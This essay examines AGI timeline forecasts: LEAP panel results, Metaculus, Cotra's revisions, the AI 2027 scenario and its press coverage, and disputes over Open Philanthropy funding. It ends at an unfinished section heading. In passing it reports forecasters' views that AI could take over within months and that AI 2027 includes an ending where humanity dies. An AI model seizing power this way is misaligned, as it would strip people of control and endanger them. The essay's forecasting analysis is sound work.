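The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from each person's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between them, two sources that the Metaculus curve does not separate.

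In April and May 2026 the institute asked the panel about AGI, with a demanding definition. A commercially available system would have to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. It could cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. (A footnote gives a different test, in which AI beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks.)

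The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) puts the experts' median at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. These years assume that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert had first given that an 80% chance.

Without that assumption, the median is later. The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional one reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. A straight line between the 2050 and 2065 figures puts that at around 2057, about seven years later than the headline date. This is approximate because it combines medians from two separate answers. The institute's own heading leaves out the condition, as does Lee (2026), *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean comparison of AGI forecasts that otherwise reproduces the definition carefully.

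The panel was also forecasting a vote, because the question counts AGI as having arrived when more than half of the panellists agree that it has. They might take years to agree about a system that already meets the definition. An earlier LEAP question caused a dispute over this kind of forecast. Panellists had predicted what share of the panel would choose each of three scenarios for 2030, and the institute had reported the results as probabilities. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* objected that a predicted share is not a probability. Someone might expect 30% of the panel to say that progress had been rapid and still think it very unlikely that this would be the panel's main verdict. The institute agreed to correct some of its wording.

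### How much do definition, wording and population matter?

The median date for AGI was 2033 among Metaculus users in February 2026 and 2050 among LEAP's experts a few months later. To find out why they differ, someone would have to ask one group the other group's question, which nobody seems to have done. But in several other comparisons, only one thing changed, or nearly so.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Medians | Gap |
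|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone: all tasks or all occupations | Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 and 2110 | 63 years |
| Wording: giving years or probabilities | Same survey, all tasks | 2043 and 2063 | 20 years |
| Milestone: weakly general AI or AGI | Metaculus, October 2025 | 2027 and 2033 | 6 years |
| Population: AI researchers or followers of AI forecasting | All tasks | 2047 and 2030 | 17 years |
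| Population: experts or superforecasters | LEAP's AGI question, 2026 | 2050 and 2047 | 3 years |

The fourth row compares the 2023 researchers with 421 people who answered a survey about what would happen in 2025, run by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They answered more than a year after the researchers did, so some of the 17-year gap reflects newer evidence. Most had found the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X, and people who read about AI forecasting for pleasure tend to expect AGI soon.

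The last two rows suggest that forecasting skill affects the date less than how people came to take part. LEAP's superforecasters and experts nearly agree, while the two self-selected groups, on Metaculus and in the AI Digest survey, give much earlier dates. In 2022, superforecasters using the Metaculus definition of AGI gave a 25% chance of it by 2048. In February 2026, Metaculus users gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029. The definition was the same, so the 19-year gap comes from the different populations and three and a half years of news.

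Different definitions probably also explain part of the gap between 2033 and 2050, since an AI could easily meet one long before the other. It isn't obvious which definition is harder to meet. LEAP's doesn't require a robot, but it does require AGI to outperform very good professionals in every office job at a reasonable price.

### How good are these forecasters at shorter range?

Nobody can check a median of 2050 yet, but many of the same people have made other predictions that can now be checked. The AI Digest's 421 forecasters did well on benchmarks. They expected AI to score 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2025, and it scored 40.7%. On a benchmark of machine learning research, they predicted 1.1 and the result was 1.13. They slightly overestimated AI's performance on a test of software repairs and underestimated its cybersecurity performance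 by 20 percentage points.

They did much worse on revenue. The median forecast for the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the true figure was $30.4 billion. Some people may have anchored on the survey's starting figure, which was out of date. Epoch AI calculates that this can't be the whole explanation, because even tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

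The most important result for judging AGI dates from these scores is that people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later. Their disagreement is often about what benchmarks mean. Two people can predict next year's FrontierMath score correctly while one thinks it brings AGI close and the other thinks it has little bearing on ordinary work. Cotra came third of the 421, which is good evidence of her skill at one-year forecasts but weak evidence about any date decades away.

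In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) looked back over a longer period, including at the predictions he made as a member of LEAP. In August 2025 he expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% by 2030. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, but AI reached 94% by September 2026. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and the heads of AI companies were only a little too optimistic.

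Scoring forecasts before they are due makes underestimates easier to find than overestimates. In October 2026, Todd could tell that a prediction for the end of the year was too low if AI had already passed it, but he could not yet show that one was too high. He notes that his own revenue forecast of $225 billion may still turn out to be an overestimate. This bias is unlikely to explain all the underestimates, given their size. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he had predicted 23% for the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% a year early.

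The errors also have a common cause. AI progress sped up in 2024, and Todd says that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often predicted something between the old trend and the new one. Anyone who did the same would underestimate progress on many benchmarks at once, so those misses are closer to a single mistake than to many independent ones. Forecasters were mostly right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment. If they underestimate AI's abilities but are about right on its economic effects, their record is a better reason to bring forward a date for AGI than one for transformative AI in Cotra's sense.

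Some forecasts can't be scored. The investor Nathan Benaich publishes the annual *State of AI Report* and grades his own predictions. Of the ten he made in 2025, he counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. His last prediction for the following year is "AGI 2027". Lee points out that it doesn't define AGI, so it is unclear how Benaich will grade it.

The largest miss was in mathematics. In another survey, of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Murphy and colleagues found that LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or help substantially, by 2040. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. He had given a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027.

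The researchers were well placed to know the field, yet the event seems to have come 28 years before their median date of 2054. This doesn't prove that they chose the median badly, because a median leaves a 50% chance of an earlier date. But it shows that a distant median gives little assurance that an event won't come early.

We still don't know how far this should move other long-range forecasts. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, such as who will win an election, but that researchers still need to learn how this success declines on other types of question. They don't know this about human forecasters either. LEAP's experts gave their 2050 median four months before the Millennium result. Because the institute follows the same panel over time, it can ask them again with the same definition.

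## How are changes to a published date read?

When a forecaster changes a published median, people compare the new year with the old one as they remember it. In August 2022, two years after her report, Cotra moved her median for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. That ten-year shift applies only to the median. The year by which she gave a 10% chance moved six years earlier, from about 2032 to 2026, and the year for 60% moved fourteen years earlier, from about 2064 to 2050.

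The near-term probabilities matter more to anyone making plans. Cotra now gave about 15% by 2030 and 35% by 2036, more than double the 15% she had given for 2036 two years earlier.

The new median was also sensitive to small changes in Cotra's estimates. Her probability rose by almost four percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040, then by only one point a year until 2050. If she had given 45% for 2040 instead of 50% and left her other probabilities unchanged, the median would have been 2043. Several readers questioned the sudden slowdown. Cotra replied that spending on AI was growing unusually fast and couldn't keep doing so into the 2040s or 2050s, but she expected her numbers to shift if she thought about them more.

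### Why Cotra changed her mind

Part of the ten-year shift comes from a change in what Cotra thought transformative AI required, which she described as a lower bar. This was her main reason for the revision, and it had little to do with new results. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of developing AI. If people needed ten more years to build an AI scientist, but automating AI development made the field ten times faster, the remaining work would take one year. Automating one field should also take a smaller model than automating all of them, and the model could learn from quicker feedback.

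Another part of the change was a correction: she had underestimated by a factor of nearly ten how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. With effective compute growing 2.4 times a year, as her inputs implied, that error alone amounts to about two and a half years.

She also took account of Davidson's work on how AI could speed up its own development, and of benchmark scores that had risen faster than forecasters expected. On the other side, newer research suggested that large models need more training data than she had assumed. Companies had also made less commercial use of language models than she expected, though ChatGPT came out less than four months later.

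Cotra worried that publishing a forecast had made it harder to revise. A big change would make people think less of her earlier judgement, so she had an incentive to update it too slowly. But most of her friends and colleagues expected AI soon, and people constantly told her that her dates were too late and hardly ever that they were too early. She didn't know how to correct for either pressure.

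### A title with no room for "median"

The day after Cotra's update, Stein-Perlman (2022) shared it on the Effective Altruism Forum under the title *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* and urged people to read or at least skim the original. A reader, Yonatan Cale, asked him to add "median" and "~15% probability by 2030" to the title so that nobody would think Cotra considered the world safe until 2040.

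Stein-Perlman replied four minutes later that his original title had included "median". The forum's front page cuts titles off after one line, and the word had pushed out "2040" and the icon showing that the post was a link, which he thought mattered more. He understood the statistic but dropped the word for lack of space, which is probably a common way for ranges to disappear. Readers could still follow the link to the rest of the forecast.

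Cotra's later forecasts are easy to misread for a different reason. By 2025 she gave roughly a 25% chance by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2031 or 2032, but for a weaker milestone, in which AI multiplies the labour behind AI research by ten. Comparing that median with her earlier one of 2050 makes it look as if her forecast had moved almost twenty years closer. One commenter instead compared probabilities for the same dates. Cotra's 2020 model gave about 5% by 2028 and 9–11% by 2031 or 2032, so her new figures were around five times higher. The commenter treated this as a lower limit on her change of mind because the old model predicted when someone could afford to train the AI, which would be before it arrived. The chance of arrival by those dates implied by the old model was therefore even lower.

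### Why the scenario kept 2027

The AI Futures Project's best-known date, 2027, came from its story AI 2027. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when the team began drafting the story in January 2024. By publication in April 2025, his median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, Lifland explained that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. The whole team still thought 2027 was the most likely year or close to it. The numerical forecasts published alongside the story were mainly there to explain the team's reasoning, and the team did not use them to set the story's date.

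The mode, or single most likely date, can reasonably come before the median in a scenario like this. One commenter compared it to planning a project. The steps you write out might add up to four months, but you would tell your boss six because something usually goes wrong. A scenario with no unexpected delays is like the four-month plan. The reader he was answering replied that this makes 2027 the date if things go faster than expected.

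When the scenario launched, Scott Alexander, who had rewritten it to make it more engaging, suggested on Astral Codex Ten that readers think of it as "80th percentile fast". He meant that the team saw about a one in five chance of things moving at least that quickly. Kokotajlo also told an interviewer that his guess was now 2028. Anyone who followed the team closely could have known that the year in the title was earlier than their medians.

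### What the January 2026 headlines compared

At the end of December 2025, the group released a new model with later dates for the automation of coding. Several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his date for AI destroying humanity. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, reprinted from the Guardian, reported that he had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". TechCentral.ie reported that Kokotajlo and his colleagues now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and to reach superintelligence in 2034.

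Inc's article, reposted as *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), said the expert had predicted that the world would end in April 2027. In the scenario, AI is only close to automating coding in early 2027, and humanity dies in only one of the two endings, in 2030.

The AI Futures Project published a correction that described several mistakes by reporters. Some had implied that the authors were confident about 2027, and some had compared the old modal year with the new model's output or with Kokotajlo's new median. They had also attributed dates from the project's website to Kokotajlo, when the site at the time showed results for Lifland's inputs by default.

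The table shows how much these choices matter. It follows the project's convention of treating a bare year as the middle of that year.

| Comparison | Before | After | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year in the title with the press date for superintelligence | 2027 | 2034 | 7 years |
| Kokotajlo's old mode with his new median for AGI | 2027 | December 2030 | 3.5 years |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI, old and new | 2028 | December 2030 | 2.5 years |
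| Kokotajlo's mode for AGI, old and new | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |
| Lifland's median for AGI, old and new | 2031 | January 2035 | 3.5 years |

Both authors had moved to later dates, so the newspapers had the direction right. But the seven-year delay compares one man's most likely year with the output of a model run on another man's inputs. Even Kokotajlo's 2.5-year shift was already mostly public by January. He had said "around 2030" in November, so only about five months of the shift were new.

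The website's dates weren't Lifland's final view either, so a reporter who gave them as his opinion would have misstated it. His all-things-considered median for the automation of coding was about a year and a half later than the model's, because he expected the model to contain mistakes and to leave out data shortages. His median for AGI was a year and a half earlier than the model's, because the model left out AI's effect on chip-making and the wider economy.

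Nor did the revision mean that AI had slowed down much. With Lifland's middling inputs, the old model automated coding in January 2027 and the new one in December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributed those five years roughly as follows:

| Reason for the later date | Years |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI in research before coding is fully automated | 2 |
| Slower projected growth in computing power and staff | 1 |
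| Counting the computation needed for experiments | 1 |
| New estimates of other inputs | 1 |

Only about 0.6 years, part of the last row, came from AI improving more slowly on METR's coding tasks than the authors had expected. Much of the first row came from fixing a bug and correcting a faulty assumption that research doesn't get harder as it advances. A headline about forecasters finding errors in their model would have been more accurate than one about a delay to AI.

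Lifland's own forecast changed less than the model's. He had already distrusted the old model and put his median for a "superhuman coder" at 2030. His new median for full automation of coding was mid-2032, two years later. The new milestone is slightly easier to reach, so his forecast for the same milestone probably moved a little more than that.

The authors accepted some of the blame, admitting that they hadn't reported their new mode or old medians very prominently. They changed the website to show Kokotajlo's inputs. In the comments on the correction, the AI Futures Project said it had written to each publication's contact address. Only one replied, and it denied that anything was wrong.

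### The dates moved back

The group's dates began moving earlier again within three months. Its 2026 updates cover three milestones. The first, an automated coder, is good enough that a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The second, a superhuman AI researcher, makes the company's human researchers unnecessary too. The third, TED-AI, which the group also calls AGI, matches top experts at virtually all cognitive work.

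| Published | Automated coder | Superhuman AI researcher | TED-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | – | December 2030 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | – | About mid-2029 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | 50% before 2029 | – |
| November 2026 (all authors) | – | Likely in 2027 | 35–65% before 2028 |

Except in the last row, the forecasts are Kokotajlo's. The forecast for the superhuman researcher moved by about a year in less than three months. Someone who compared the August date for coding with the November date for research would think that little had changed.

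In April, the AI Futures Project said it had underestimated how fast the length of coding tasks AI can complete was doubling. Kokotajlo's estimate of the doubling time fell from five and a half months to four, and Lifland's fell to four and a half. Lifland's median date for the automated coder moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

Kokotajlo also lowered his requirement for an automated coder. He had thought it should be able to complete tasks that take a person three years, with 80% reliability, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him enough to reduce this to one year. Dividing the requirement by three removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at his new rate. On that simple calculation, over a third of his shift came from the lower requirement. Part of Cotra's shift in 2022 also came from lowering hers.

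By August the group had added two other ways of estimating the date for automated coding, one based on revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's 80% interval ran from January 2027 to April 2030 and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070, according to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Their 90th percentiles were about 40 years apart, although their medians differed by only about two years.

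### What changed in November

The November revision depended mostly on one report by METR, which had spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic with access to internal data and staff. METR estimated that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. On those figures, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9, where 0.9 is the increase over the earlier pace).

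Lifland and colleagues calculated that this put AI's effect on research five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November. They all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development by much.

The evidence has weak points. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, points out that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the test questions were. If the 80% share is kept, AI alone could be raising the pace of progress to about 1.1 to 2.5 times normal. The public report also left out the evidence for METR's judgement that growth in training computation could not explain the change.

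Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors. They tried several methods, most of which gave dates in 2027, though one based on staff members' reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. Most of the methods use data about Anthropic from the same few sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be. Lifland and colleagues also couldn't work out why their own model had been so far off.

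Some coverage was again inaccurate when a date moved closer. According to the summary line on 凤凰网, the forecast for a superhuman AI researcher moved five months closer. The new forecast was in fact five months earlier than the date in the fictional scenario, and more than ten months earlier than the previous forecast. The headline of *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), on the defence news site Defense One, was that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". The word "may" is fair, but the forecasters' firmest prediction was about a superhuman AI researcher, which is not yet superintelligence.

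Other forecasters changed their dates after the same report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and that Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz also devotes a section to the many sceptics.

### Was it a mistake to put a year in the title?

Yudkowsky accused the team of giving up credibility "come 2027" for a short-term gain, to the detriment of people who were more careful. One of the authors replied that the team had interviewed Yudkowsky early in the project and would probably have picked another title if he had objected then. The team had surveyed its members on the name, and the other candidates included "What 2027 Looks Like" and "Crunchtime 2027". The proposed web address for another candidate, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", also ended in 2027.

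On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader called it "a bit disingenuous" to choose the most likely year when the authors' medians were later. The reader feared that once 2027 had passed, the public would dismiss the whole warning. Lifland answered that using the most likely year is fine as long as it falls between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles and the authors are open about it. The title's year falls within that range if it is a one in five scenario, as Alexander described it. As for openness, the authors stated their uncertainty several times but said they had not made their medians prominent enough.

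AI 2027 shows more uncertainty about how its story ends than about when AI takes off. Lifland told AXRP that one reason for writing two endings was to avoid seeming too confident in a single outcome. But the extinction and survival endings split only after AI has taken off in 2027, so readers came away with the same year whichever ending they chose.

The usual defence of naming a concrete year is that it attracts people who would never look at a probability distribution. Many people read AI 2027, including US Vice President JD Vance, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), but nobody can say how many read it because of the year in its title. Lifland thinks stories feel more real than abstract arguments, and he gives Alexander's rewriting much of the credit for the scenario's success. An equally vivid story with a less specific title might have done as well. One commenter doubted this, and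 thought the title had been worth it even if AI arrived later.

Oliver Habryka, who had some influence on the project, offered a better argument. He wrote that people who believe AI is coming soon should say so loudly, so that others can take the danger seriously and hold them to their prediction if they are wrong. This works only if the title gives the date they believe, and by April 2025 neither Kokotajlo nor Lifland thought AGI was more likely than not by the end of 2027.

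The title misled people about how confident the authors were, as the January articles show, but it explains less of the supposed delay. If the team had called the scenario "AI 2028", the press's 2034 would still have been six years later. The larger problem was that reporters compared different people, statistics and milestones.

2027 hasn't begun, so the fear that the authors would lose credibility when it passed is still untested. Newspapers treated the forecast as withdrawn a year before its date, and ten months later the authors again thought 2027 likely for one of its main events. If that event happens on time, it won't show that they were right to put a year earlier than their medians in the title. If it doesn't, many people will count it as a failed prediction, although the authors gave the event less than even odds of happening on time when they published. Before the January articles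 appeared, one reader warned that any later date would be "overblown" into an admission of failure. Kokotajlo shared the worry but thought that renaming the scenario would have serious drawbacks and would only repeat what the team had said from the start.

In July 2026 the group published a new essay called AI 2040. Axios reported that the year in this title is a goal rather than a forecast, because the group wants governments and companies to delay superintelligence until then. Anyone who knows only the titles AI 2027 and AI 2040 could easily conclude that the group's forecast had slipped by thirteen years.

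## Did median dates change what funders and governments did?

Critics of AI 2027 complained that its year was too early, but in December 2025 Yudkowsky complained that Open Philanthropy had expected AI much too late. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he wrote that this belief had been "in control of funding" and that Open Philanthropy had promoted it in public at the expense of views he considered saner.

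A list of people who cited 2050 is not enough to show that the date changed what funders or governments did. A grantmaker can mention a date without caring about it, or use it to justify something they would have done anyway. To show that the date mattered, one has to establish what the grantmaker would have done with a different one.

### Yudkowsky's charge

Yudkowsky treated Cotra's report, whose median was about thirty years away, as typical of thinking at Open Philanthropy. He recalled that when the organization's leaders disagreed with her, they generally expected AI even later. He also objected to a report by Carlsmith that put the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI at about 5%.

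Yudkowsky's evidence about funding was a conversation with staff at Open Philanthropy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group he co-founded, had sought grants from Open Philanthropy. He recalled the staff telling him in person that the two reports represented their organisation's view, and that MIRI should expect funding decisions to rest on roughly those premises.

He asked insiders to prove him wrong with evidence from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 that people who expected AI sooner, or thought it more dangerous, had decided where substantial sums went. Failing that, he wanted evidence that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind such views. Posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, invited talks by dissenters and disagreement among colleagues would not count.

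Yudkowsky also did not accept the early part of the forecast as a defence. People at Open Philanthropy had said publicly that there was at least a 10% chance of AI by 2036, and he thought that saying so had done some of the damage. In his analogy, someone on a sinking ship is shouting for everyone to get to the lifeboats. As a few passengers begin to listen, a man in a much more expensive suit announces that, by his expert analysis, there is a 10% chance of the ship sinking as early as next week.

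Quoting the early probabilities along with the median may not prevent complacency. If the early probabilities are far too low, an authority who quotes them may reassure people as much as the median would. But this reassurance does harm only if people would otherwise have taken precautions. In 2020 most people outside a small circle were not worried about AI at all, and a 10% chance by 2036 would have alarmed most of them.

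### Why a funder might ignore its own median

One of the most detailed replies came from a researcher who had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Open Philanthropy funded. The researcher agreed that a median of about thirty years and a 10% chance of ruin fairly summarised Open Philanthropy's beliefs around 2020, but said these beliefs had made little difference to its grants for technical research. The researcher argued that people almost always prefer to act on the possibility that AI comes sooner or is more dangerous, because they have the best chance of influencing those futures.

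An invented example shows how this works. Suppose a funder gives a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036, as Cotra did in 2020, and thinks that a grant made now will do ten times as much good if AI arrives by then as it will otherwise. The expected value of the grant has two parts:

AI by 2036: 0.15 × 10 = 1.5

AI later or never: 0.85 × 1 = 0.85

Early arrival accounts for 64% of the total, even though the funder thinks it unlikely. The calculation doesn't use the median, so if the chance of arrival by 2036 stays at 15%, the funder should make the same grant whether the median is 2050 or 2070.

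This is a good answer to the charge that Open Philanthropy planned its grants around 2050, but it does not show that 15% was a sensible estimate. If the chance of arrival by 2036 were 50%, early arrival would account for 91% of the value, and Open Philanthropy would also have a reason to move money to AI from its other causes. Underestimating the chance of early arrival can therefore distort a budget even when nobody pays attention to the median.

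A commenter whom others in the discussion call Buck went further. His sense was that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at scenarios where AI arrives sooner and poses more risk than Yudkowsky's figures suggest, and that many of its staff believed in both the earlier arrival and the higher risk. He thought the organisation's AI safety work would have been massively different if it had done whatever was best assuming that AI was more than thirty years away and the risk was below 10%. He acknowledged that he had given evidence for only some of this.

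The best evidence he gave was a 2016 essay by Karnofsky for Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky put the chance of advanced AI by 2036 above 10% and called this view "important to my stance". Without that view, he wrote, AI would probably still have been a focus area for the organisation, but a lower priority.

Here the decision-maker said in advance what he would have done with a different number, which is rare. But the number is an early probability, and he published it four years before Cotra's report, so her median can't have influenced it. His statement is also about how AI ranked against other causes, so we can't tell from it which grants would have been smaller, or by how much.

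Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He thought that papers tend to do more harm than good when a funder asks for them just in case, while telling researchers that AI is probably far off and won't kill everyone. He also doubted that Open Philanthropy had made people take the danger more seriously, and credited ChatGPT with that instead. Buck replied that the ship comparison was unfair, because the man in a suit was also one of the main people preparing for the ship to sink early.

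By this point the argument had moved on from the median. Buck was defending where the money went, while Yudkowsky was more concerned with how Open Philanthropy's authority affected everyone else, which even a complete list of grants would not settle.

### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, also replied. In 2021 he had given a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2060, and he now gives a more than 50% chance by "2031 or so". He accepted that his old view might count as bad timelines, depending on how foreseeable the change had been.

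Karnofsky did not accept that a poor forecast shows poor decisions. A trader can decide whether to buy a stock and how to hedge the risk without working out the full distribution of its future price. Similarly, Karnofsky had looked for actions that would turn out well across many possible dates. He said he had spent significant time asking what Open Philanthropy should be doing if it had ten years, five years or only three, and making sure it was doing the most important of those things.

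Karnofsky also thought that following the people with the shortest timelines would often have made results worse. He recalled that many of them wanted more money for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and less effort on policy. Some seemed to measure a funder's success by how much it gave away. He wouldn't want more of that attitude even if AGI were a year away.

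These are the recollections of the person responsible, who has an obvious interest in how his decisions are judged. Planning for three, five and ten years would normally leave a written record, such as a ranked list of projects for each case, and publishing it would make his account much stronger. His argument about decisions still holds, though it is limited. Yudkowsky was right that AI progress would be faster than Cotra expected, but that alone doesn't identify a grant that Open Philanthropy should have made and didn't.

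### What people around the funder believed

Yudkowsky also posted *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* on the Effective Altruism Forum. His accusation included "Oxford EA", meaning the effective altruists based in Oxford, and the replies there were mostly about that group. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped to found the movement, remembered a "Great AI Timelines Scare" in 2017, when a couple of leading safety researchers began to argue that AGI might be five years away and many others, including close advisers to people at Open Philanthropy, expected it in ten to twenty years. He had the impression that people around the funder generally expected AGI sooner than Cotra's report did.

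In 2017, Ord asked staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to draw cumulative probability curves for when AGI would arrive, without seeing each other's. The eight medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle value was 2034, then seventeen years away, which was also Ord's own median.

Ord's exercise is strong evidence against the claim that Oxford's effective altruists had a thirty-year median, since people drew their curves separately and three years before Cotra's report. It is much weaker evidence about funding, because the institute's researchers did not choose Open Philanthropy's grants, and Yudkowsky had asked who controlled the money.

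Another commenter recalled a private talk in 2018 by roughly two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy or whom it regarded as senior advisers on AI. They wanted to take short timelines seriously, but asked listeners to keep this confidential. They feared that being open about it would convince others that AI was important to get involved in, but not that it was dangerous.

If the recollection is accurate, Open Philanthropy's advisers were less attached to late dates than its publications suggested, which weakens the claim that a thirty-year median controlled its grants. But the later date was the one the public could read, which supports Yudkowsky's complaint about what the funder promoted.

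Davidson's report, which gave earlier dates than Cotra's, came out two months after ChatGPT, so a cynic might similarly suspect that Open Philanthropy had held it back until short timelines were respectable. The former Center for Human-Compatible AI researcher found this implausible, because a slow and dysfunctional organisation would have had only two months to notice the change of mood, revise its strategy, tell its staff and get a long report through review. The spreadsheet version from December 2021 also counts against the suspicion.

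By then Cotra had also announced, in August 2022, that her median had moved to 2040. A public median eighteen years away seems to be the kind of counterexample Yudkowsky asked for, but she posted it on a forum, and he had ruled out forum posts.

### Did grantees tell the funder what it wanted to hear?

Yudkowsky thought a funder could also shape beliefs without giving instructions. It can choose researchers who already agree with it, and the others will know "where their bread is buttered". He gave the example of a funder hiring superforecasters and getting back an estimate of a 1% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

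Commenters assumed Yudkowsky meant the 2022 forecasting tournament, and one of them checked its report. The superforecasters' 5th percentile for the gold medal was 2025, so they had given it at least a 5% chance by then, which is still low but five times the figure he used.

A more serious objection is that the superforecasters disagreed with the funder. Cotra had assumed a $1 billion training run in 2025, while the superforecasters expected the largest run to cost only $300 million even in 2050. One commenter argued that if they had been trying to please Open Philanthropy, they would have been much more optimistic about AI progress. The commenter thought it simpler to conclude that almost everyone had underestimated AI in the 2020s.

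Yudkowsky replied that a funder may want a particular kind of disagreement. Open Philanthropy had held a contest for essays that challenged its views on AI, and he said all the prize money went to entries arguing for later dates or lower risk. He suggested that the superforecasters may have noticed which kind of criticism was welcome. The commenter answered that one could just as easily tell the opposite story, that the funder wants superforecasters to hold more extreme views so that its own look moderate.

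No set of forecasts could be evidence against the conformity theory if agreement and disagreement with the funder both count as signs of the funder's influence. In the exchange, Yudkowsky did concede that the superforecasters were more likely than he had thought to have written an honest but terrible report.

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher and former technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, had also commissioned forecasts that turned out far too low. He said in the discussion that Open Philanthropy had paid for them. He guessed that the main effect of its involvement was that he used the forecasting company Hypermind instead of its competitor Good Judgment. As a check, he also worked with some very good forecasters who specialised in AI, and the rate of progress surprised them too.

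The former Center for Human-Compatible AI researcher recalled that, while working there, they had asked someone from Open Philanthropy what that person believed about some question. The person refused to answer because they didn't want grantees to fit their work too closely to the funder's beliefs. The researcher found this frustrating and tried to argue them out of it.

This is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's memory that staff told MIRI which premises to address, although different employees may have behaved differently. Keeping quiet in meetings could also have only a limited effect, because applicants could read Cotra's report themselves. The researcher admitted that grantees might have conformed anyway and that some communities deferred to Open Philanthropy a lot, but attributed this more to its reputation for careful thinking than to its money. The researcher saw just as much deference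 to Yudkowsky among Yudkowsky's own readers.

### What grant records could settle

Alexander, summarising Cotra's report on Astral Codex Ten in 2022, called it "likely to affect millions of dollars in funding". That was a reasonable expectation, but nobody in the 2025 dispute named a grant whose size the report had changed.

The closest example to a documented decision is a grant to MIRI. According to one commenter, Open Philanthropy's account of the grant said that it could have chosen any amount between $0.5 million and $1.5 million, and that it chose the lowest for signalling reasons. The commenter had also heard that academics had dismissed MIRI as cranks, and that staff worried about being associated with it. If this is right, the grant was up to $1 million smaller because of concern about reputation, not because of the expected date of AGI.

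Searching the published list of grants can mislead. Open Philanthropy seems to have funded Steinhardt's forecasts by paying Hypermind directly, but a commenter arguing with Yudkowsky concluded that it probably hadn't funded them, after finding no fitting grant that mentioned Steinhardt or his university.

In principle, Cotra's revision of August 2022 offers a better test. If the median determined funding, Open Philanthropy should then have shifted towards work that would produce results sooner. But ChatGPT came out less than four months later. In between, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, along with its founder's charity, another large source of money for AI safety. Either event could have changed Open Philanthropy's grants even if Cotra had not revised her median.

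Internal documents would be more useful than funding totals. A note rejecting an application because it assumed AI would arrive too soon would directly support Yudkowsky's claim that a thirty-year median controlled the funding. A memo approving a grant because it would help if AI arrived within five years would support Buck and Karnofsky's claim that most of the money went to preparing for earlier dates. Neither side produced such a document, so both claims are unproven.

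### What governments did with the dates

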